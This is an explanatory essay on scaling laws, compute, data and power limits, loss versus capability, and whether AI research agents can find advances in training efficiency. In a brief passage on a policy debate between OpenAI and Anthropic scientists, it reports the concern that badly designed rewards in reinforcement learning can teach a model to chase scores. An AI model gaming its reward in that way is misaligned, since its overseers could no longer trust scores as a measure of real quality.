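# Can AI systems find the theory that would overcome scaling limits? Mechanisms and evidence of novel research by language models

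## How language models are trained and what counts as a new result

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots run on language models, as do systems that write software and prove theorems. Language models have improved partly because developers trained larger ones on more text with more computing power ("compute" for short), but each further gain from scaling up costs more than the last. A better training method, or a better theory of why training works, could lower that cost. People have looked for such advances for years, and they have recently begun using AI systems to search too. Judging how far these systems have got requires knowing what training does to a model and deciding what counts as a discovery.

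### From text to a trained model

A model handles text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers also published the training data. It comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to make the models.

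Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a test passage, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss for the passage is the average of these values, and lower is better. It cannot fall to zero, because nobody can always predict how a sentence will continue. The reducible loss is the part that a better or larger model could still remove.

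Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to make the true token more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports repeating this over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more specialized text and another 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not very useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on the later stages, describes a freshly pretrained model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

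Pretraining turned out to be unusually predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss depends on model size, the amount of text and compute, and found smooth curves. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such measurements. Ten times the compute removes a certain fraction of the reducible loss, and another tenfold increase removes about the same fraction of what is left. This made building a very large model less risky, because a team could train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how a far more expensive model would perform before paying for it. Companies built bigger models because the curves showed loss falling as models grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that even a large increase in compute may reduce loss only modestly. It also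 treats the law as a local fit rather than a theorem, since different training regimes can follow different slopes.

Later stages turn the predictor into something that responds to requests. Developers show the model examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate, and often adjust it toward answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. For Olmo 3, a generator wrote the attempts while a trainer ran alongside it and used them to update the parameters. Verma argues for the method on the grounds that a model can find a strategy that none of the examples contained, though how far this takes it beyond its training text is disputed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026)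 counts about 45 billion tokens of data for all of Olmo 3's stages after the base model, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text.

### Longer answers and agents

A trained model can do better on a question if it computes for longer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering or by pursuing several lines at once. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, tested this with Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think on 30 problems of mathematical-olympiad difficulty. Accuracy rose substantially as they increased the compute by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. A version from January 2026 matched the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the compute. Doctoral-level exercises showed the same pattern at much lower accuracy, and the team concluded that longer computation alone would not be enough for the model to do research.

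So they built an agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a program it can run, and takes many steps toward a goal. Their agent, Aletheia, has one component that drafts a solution, another that looks for flaws and a third that revises. The cycle repeats until the checking component approves the solution or the agent reaches its limit on attempts. Separating checking from drafting helped because the underlying model detected errors that it had missed while generating the solution.

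Research needs a longer cycle, called the research loop, in which an agent proposes an idea, tests it, records the outcome and chooses the next idea. People still do parts of this work. In the arrangement that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes for mathematics and machine learning, a person supplies a research plan, the agent runs experiments under it without supervision, and the person steers and audits. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes the developers' ratings, from one to five, of how independently AI did each part of their work. Running experiments reached level four, at which AI plans and iterates toward goals that people set. Designing the model architecture and learning algorithms stayed around two and never rose above three. These ratings are one team's impressions, but they are useful because architecture and learning algorithms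 are among the most likely places to find a way around the limits of scaling.

Agents can also work in large groups. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working together reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

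### Four kinds of research output

Headlines use the word "discovery" for results of very different importance. The least important kind is a tuned setting. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one record came from lowering a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15. This improvement could be found by patiently trying different values, without a new idea.

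A new combination joins known methods that nobody had joined before. In mathematics, a group is a set of objects with a rule for combining them, and mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof that at least one group cannot be approximated this way. Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, nevertheless called the result creative, which suggests that a new combination is not necessarily a lesser kind of result.

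A new method is a procedure that did not exist before and that others can use. The training contest also produced a new method called Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters. Developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

A new explanatory theory shows why something happens. Robert Boyle found by measurement that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. The kinetic theory of gases later explained this rule as a result of the motion of molecules, and so also showed when the rule would fail. Scaling laws, like Boyle's law, were found by measurement. A theory that explained them might show developers which features of the data or the model set the slope of the curve, and so what to change. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians long prized solving famous problems above building theories,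 and that some began to call theory the real goal once AI overtook people at solving problems in some areas. Juhász reports the view that AI is not yet good at theory, but adds that this might soon change.

### New, correct and useful

A result can be new, correct or useful, and none of these implies another. Suppose an agent experiments overnight on a small language model and reports three claims to its owner. The first is that feeding in the documents in alphabetical order halves the training time. This is new, but it is wrong because the agent misread a clock, and acting on it would waste money. The second is that starting the same run from a different random number barely changes the final loss. This is correct, but every practitioner knows it and the owner can do nothing with it. The third is an old rule of thumb that loss stops falling after 100,000 steps. This is neither new nor correct,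 since the loss keeps falling slowly, but it is useful because the owner believes it, stops the runs early, and saves a third of the bill with almost no drop in quality.

Real results come apart in the same way. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions, and human graders could reach a definite verdict on 200:

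| What the graders found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem, with the solution located in the literature | 5 |
| Correct for the intended problem, but the literature already held another solution | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new, for all or part of the intended problem | 4 |

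Of the 63 correct proofs, only 13 addressed the real question, and only four of those were new. The team's experts thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the success rate is out of date, but anyone counting AI discoveries still has to check whether each result is correct, addresses the real question, and is new.

A novel result is a correct result that is absent from the earlier literature, whether it uses known ideas or a new one. Its usefulness depends on the purpose. For making AI training more efficient, a result is useful only if it lets a model reach the same capability with less compute or data. The Navier–Stokes proof is a major novel result, but it does not make training more efficient.

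### What a verifier does

A verifier is any procedure that automatically accepts, rejects or scores a proposed result, such as Lean or a set of tests for a computer program. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than others. A sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve, whereas a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei argues that AI learns a task most easily when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checks are quick and can run in bulk, and the score closely tracks real quality and can rank answers. Wei therefore predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. AI has beaten most popular benchmarks, which is suggestive evidence, but Wei concedes that a benchmark would probably not have become popular if it were hard to check.

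Verifiers supply the scores that shape a model during reinforcement learning. During research, they let an agent make thousands of attempts while people look only at those that pass. But a verifier checks only what its designers built it to check. In one of Verma's training runs, the score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Lean checks the code of a proof, but not whether that code matches the written paper. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

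When no exact check exists, developers can break quality down into explicit criteria and have a language model grade an answer on each. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the drawback is that this method depends strongly on how good the grader is.

The evidence on AI research can be grouped by how the results are checked. A computer can confirm a formal proof line by line, although a check in a proof assistant such as Lean doesn't establish that the proof is new or important. A computer can also time a program or count its operations. A change to model training can be checked by measuring the loss, but each measurement requires a training run, and a gain on a small model may vanish on a large one. Research ideas and papers go to human reviewers, who disagree, and laboratory claims require experiments. An explanatory theory is even harder to check because no program can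 score it. People have to derive predictions, test them, and decide whether the theory explains anything.

### Who gets the credit

When people choose the problem and a model finds the answer, the usual proposal is that only the people can be authors. Pennock (2026) defends this view in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, arguing that nobody can hold an AI agent morally responsible for its contribution, so the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did, and answer questions about the result. Feng and colleagues applied the same principle to a paper in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia generated all the mathematics, and a human wrote the final text and signed it.

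Authorship in this sense is little evidence of where the ideas came from, which is what matters for judging AI research. Feng and colleagues propose recording that separately, with one scale for how much the AI contributed, another for how significant the result is, and a published card of the main prompts and outputs. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would assess the human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even where a person did it by hand. People would still get credit for choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively, introducing new concepts and taking responsibility.

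That rule is hard to apply to Navier–Stokes. The Clay Mathematics Institute had put the problem on its prize list in 2000, so picking it took little insight. OpenAI's staff set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove the statement, moved agents over from other problems when a related question was settled, and passed useful findings between groups. These decisions directed the work but fell well short of supplying the proof, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Some of the credit also belongs to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who never worked with the system. Scientific American reported that they originally developed the approach the agents used.

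A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) gives the conventional answer that authors cite such predecessors, including everyone whose work went into the training data, but do not list them as co-authors. This works only if the citations are included, and the mathematician Steven Miller complained to Howlett that an OpenAI proof about packing spheres presented an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote as if it were original. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, asks AI companies to search the literature and cite whoever had an idea first, even if the model reached it independently. It also asks them to publish the prompts and the estimated cost and, when they release many results at once, to report how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve.

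## Where adding compute and data meets limits

One formula and a few lines of algebra show how quickly the resources needed to lower loss increase, and roughly how much text, hardware, electricity and money further scaling would take.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

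L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size and B/D^β the penalty for limited training text. Together, these penalties make up the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

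The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test it. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The measurements implied that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same compute, so the team gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using extra compute mostly to enlarge the model. For ten times the compute, it advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text.

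The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in its paper made the error worse. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods and Chinchilla itself.

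Under the corrected formula, Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, with a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, but its penalties are about 0.08 each, which reduces the reducible loss from 0.18 to 0.16.

### How fast reducible loss falls

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. On a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means cutting the text by about 1%. The size penalty then falls by α percent and the data penalty rises by β percent. The best split is the one where these changes cancel:

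α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and halving the reducible loss means halving both. Halving the size penalty takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters. Halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. Compute grows with the product of the two, which gives the general rule:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the published exponents, γ is (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss takes a model 7.7 times as large and 11.9 times as much text, or about 90 times the compute. Ten times the compute removes only 30% of the reducible loss.

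The corrected exponents give γ = 0.178 and a lower factor of 49. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports another fit, to DeepMind's runs on a different collection of text, with both exponents at 0.353, which implies a factor of 51. So about 50 is a better estimate than 90. This is still a large increase, and a second halving requires another factor of 50.

The formula is fairly reliable for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, but less reliable for predicting the loss of a much larger model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the formula's advice on dividing the budget holds up well. This is because the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale when α and β are nearly equal. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes fitting the formula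 to DeepMind's lower-compute runs and testing it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, and even 50 times the compute only roughly halves the part of the loss that scaling can reduce.

### Text, chips, power, money and time

Even so, the formula is good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates. Suppose a developer has completed a well-balanced run of 10^26 operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, and wants to halve the reducible loss, then halve it again. The figures below use the corrected exponents and 20 tokens per parameter. They assume Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, running for four months at 40% of its top speed. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and rents for two dollars an hour.

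| | Starting run | After one halving | After two halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^29 |
| Parameters | 0.9 trillion | 6 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 130 trillion | 900 trillion |
| H100 chips | 25,000 | 1.2 million | 60 million |
| Power | 35 megawatts | 1.7 gigawatts | 85 gigawatts |
| Rent | $140 million | $7 billion | $350 billion |

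Real costs would be lower because newer chips do several times as much work per watt and per dollar, and many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But a tenfold saving would not offset the added cost of one halving.

Text is the only item on the list that money cannot simply buy more of. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition. The first halving would use less than half of that stock, and the second would need three times the whole stock. Good text runs short sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times to train Chinchilla in 2022. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but the gains faded after that.

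Epoch AI's first forecast of when text would run out now looks too early. In 2022 it estimated that high-quality text would probably be exhausted before 2026, and in 2024 it moved full use of the stock to between 2026 and 2032. The earlier date has passed, and OpenAI's models got better at predicting text unusually fast in 2026. The supply of text is still under pressure, partly because developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They do this because a small model trained for longer costs less to operate than an equally good large one. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 150 tokens per parameter.

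Chips limit the size of a model both in training and in public use. A model with trillions of parameters must fit in the memory of many closely linked chips, and a company that cannot serve it to customers has less reason to train it. Vladimir Nesov, who tracks AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expected that Nvidia's largest linked system, announced for 2027, would not be mostly in place until 2029. On that estimate, companies without large numbers of Google's chips would have to wait until then to offer the next size of flagship model to all their users.

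The power and money needed for one halving look manageable, but the amounts needed for two look unrealistic. One halving takes 1.7 gigawatts, which two large nuclear reactors could supply. Two take 85 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. Companies have so far spent much less on a single training run than the amounts in the table's later columns. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Simon Willison quotes on a programming blog.

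Time also limits scaling. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so extra chips can shorten a run only so far. Training for years has a different drawback, because the developer commits to the chips and methods available at the start. Suppose these improve by a factor of e^g a year and the developer must finish by a fixed date. A run of t years then achieves effective compute proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is largest when t = 1/g. If chips and methods together become three times as effective each year, the best length is about eleven months. If they become six times as effective, it is under seven months. Researchers at Epoch AI made a version of this argument in 2022.

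The leading companies have not been pushing against all these limits at once. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, described the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That puts them to the left of the table's first column. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not just from more compute, as another IT之家 article reported. He still called compute an important foundation of AI research. Companies can use it for thousands of experiments as well as for one very large training run.

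### Why loss is not capability

All of this concerns loss, which is an incomplete measure of how useful a model is. Most of the tokens in a test passage have nothing to do with whether a model can find the error in a proof, and pretraining loss does not measure the effect of whatever developers do to the model after pretraining.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's floor of 1.8 because OpenAI measures them on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would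 leave a model just as uncertain. It fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for GPT-4.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve, and compared loss with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds this index by combining many benchmarks into one number, taking a model's best score on each and correcting for guessing and for known mistakes in the tests. The corrections can be large. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the main tiers contained errors. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from the version of the index that Anthropic uses internally:

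| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without that training, is clearly the best of the four at predicting text but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predict text almost equally well, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

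The two chief scientists were arguing about safety policy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, and that it might push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. They largely agree on the facts. Pachocki also says that reasoning before an answer greatly increases capability without lowering loss, and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

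Pachocki also makes the larger claim that new abilities tend to appear as loss falls. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts this account but doubts that it shows lower loss caused the results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. His doubt seems right. To separate the effects, a company would have to give the same later training to two models with different losses, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

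Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, E, on OpenAI's test, loss will fall more slowly, but each small drop will bring a larger jump in intelligence. Nobody knows where that floor is. If Pachocki is right, the factor of 50 overstates the problem, because what a model can do could show hardly any diminishing returns even if loss shows steep ones.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

In late 2024 many people concluded that scaling had stopped working. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long one of the strongest believers in larger models, told a conference in December that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", since there is only one internet to train on. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, pointed out that for a year companies had released surprisingly good small models but no dramatically better large ones. Anthropic had announced a large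 model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and then held it back, and OpenAI had done the same with a model known as Orion. Some analysts thought the companies were keeping the large models to train smaller ones. Lee replied that they could also have sold the large models. OpenAI was charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so customers would evidently pay for a much better model.

The case for these limits looked stronger after OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and it trailed the reasoning models. OpenAI's loss figures have since strengthened it further. Mowshowitz points out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

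The best argument against the claim that scaling had hit a wall is that companies had hardly tried scaling beyond GPT-4. The models they deployed in 2023 and 2024 probably used at most five times the compute of the original GPT-4. By the corrected formula, five times the compute removes only a quarter of the reducible loss, so the scaling law predicted a small improvement. Hitting a wall would have meant improving less than that. GPT-5 wasn't a failed attempt at scaling either, because OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI put its effort into a smaller model because it was short of time and the later stages of training are harder to extend on a large new model.

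Meanwhile, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Since those models arrived, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. These comparisons assume that every point on the index is worth the same. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Progress that seems to stall on one benchmark can appear as a large jump on another. This makes any precise figure for the acceleration less reliable, but it gives little support to the idea that progress had stopped.

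The loss also began to fall again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's newest models have a far lower loss than GPT-5.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden real progress in the flat years. The test set is also small. However, a result from Microsoft makes the recent low values more credible. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

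So pretraining at OpenAI stalled and then recovered. Whether compute alone could have produced the recovery depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, and the model that began solving open problems reached 0.76. If the floor is 0.5 and the corrected Chinchilla exponent applies to OpenAI's code, about 12 times the compute would explain the drop, which is an ordinary amount of growth for those years. If the floor is 0.7, it would take nearly a thousand times as much, so better methods would have to explain most of the drop. OpenAI credits both long-term research and compute investments without saying how much each contributed. It also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the same kind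 of work at Anthropic.

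## Which advances would move the limits

Better training methods can change different parts of the scaling formula, so two methods that save the same amount of compute this year can save very different amounts later.

### What an advance can change

Most improvements change a constant in the scaling law but leave the slope of the curve the same. If a new method reaches any given loss with a third of the compute, each further halving of the reducible loss still takes about 50 times as much compute.

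A rarer kind of advance raises an exponent. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the compute exponent γ is 0.178. Raising it to 0.25 would cut the compute for one halving from 49 times the present run to 16 times, as would a threefold efficiency gain. (With DeepMind's published constants, a threefold gain cuts the factor from 90 to 30, and matching it means raising the exponent from 0.154 to about 0.20.) From the second halving onward, the higher exponent saves more compute than the efficiency gain. The table gives compute as a multiple of the present run and assumes that the steeper curve starts from that run's loss.

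| | One halving | Two halvings | Three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 49 | 2,400 | 118,000 |
| Threefold efficiency gain | 16 | 800 | 39,000 |
| Compute exponent of 0.25 | 16 | 260 | 4,100 |

Such a rise in the exponent would be hard to achieve. Because 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, a low exponent for either model size (α) or data (β) keeps γ low. Reaching a γ of 0.25 would mean raising both α and β from about 0.36 to 0.5. If only the data exponent improved, it would have to rise from 0.37 to nearly 0.9. Even with unlimited data, halving the part of the loss caused by limited model size would still take seven times as many parameters.

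Other advances reduce the amount of data a model needs. If a model could learn as much from one token as current models learn from two, with no extra computation per token, it would need half the data and half the compute. But many methods that save text use more compute, because they train on the same passages repeatedly or train several models on them. These methods help developers who have run out of text but can afford more compute.

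Finally, developers can change the objective, which is what training rewards. The formula then misses the gain, as it did with OpenAI's o3.

### What past advances did

The largest known gain came from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Before its introduction in 2017, the leading design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes one token at a time and compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access every earlier token directly.

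In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much this and other changes reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss. They started with a small transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the rule for updating parameters or the method for representing word order. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Because improvements overlap, combining the gains reported in individual papers exaggerates progress.

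The team then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew with compute. Loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for a modern transformer and a "retro" one without four later improvements, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. It needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent advance, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute.

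Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level of compute that the team associates with notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Moving to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent advances, the transformer and the rebalancing, account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

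The totals are much less certain than the finding that the transformer's advantage grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. A similar extrapolation to 10^23 operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that equally careful tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling slope.

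The result matters for any search that relies on small-scale experiments. A scale-dependent advance can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small model and help only in a large one. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A person or an AI agent testing thousands of ideas on small models is therefore better placed to find constant-factor gains than the rarer, more valuable scale-dependent ones.

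The benefit of the Chinchilla rebalancing also grew with scale, although it involved no new architecture. By the corrected formula, the older advice to use 1.8 times as much text for ten times the compute removes 19% of the data penalty. A balanced split between model size and text uses about three times as much text and removes 34%. The mistake mattered little in small runs but more with every increase in compute. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years, and the rebalancing is a good example. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

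An advance that eases the shortage of compute can worsen the shortage of text, as mixture-of-experts models show. These models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few, so a model can grow without a matching rise in compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain to be about twofold. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that DeepSeek's highly optimized version may have achieved a threefold gain. But these models need more text. According to *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of slides from a talk, the amount grows with all their parameters, not just those active for each token. Practitioners also report that training on the same text more than about twice harms mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones.

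Reinforcement learning on reasoning changed the training objective. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on hard science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved, though they also cost more to run. The gains were uneven at first. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that the method had been conclusively shown to work only in competitive programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

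### Why estimates of progress disagree

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute each year's methods need for the same result. Published estimates of this reduction range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 per year.

The standard figure of about three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to published language models from 2012 to 2023. It treated the transformer as a fixed sevenfold gain, worth 20% of all progress in the period, compared with the 72% that Gundlach and colleagues give it. Most of the disagreement comes from treating the gain as fixed. If an invention becomes more valuable as compute grows, a statistical model with a fixed multiplier attributes the growth to later inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers built with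 the same methods, whose efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays flat when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress from benchmark scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Meta's Llama models come in families that share one training recipe, so comparing sizes within a family shows how much capability compute buys. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give a saving of four or five, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The method also assumes that k never changes, which rules out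 the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

The highest estimates measure how fast other developers catch up with an existing capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several benchmark scores. From 2023 to 2025, it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, an advantage the leader lacked. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

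Catch-up estimates are also unreliable when they rest on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Compounding that over twelve months gives an absurd efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for its score.

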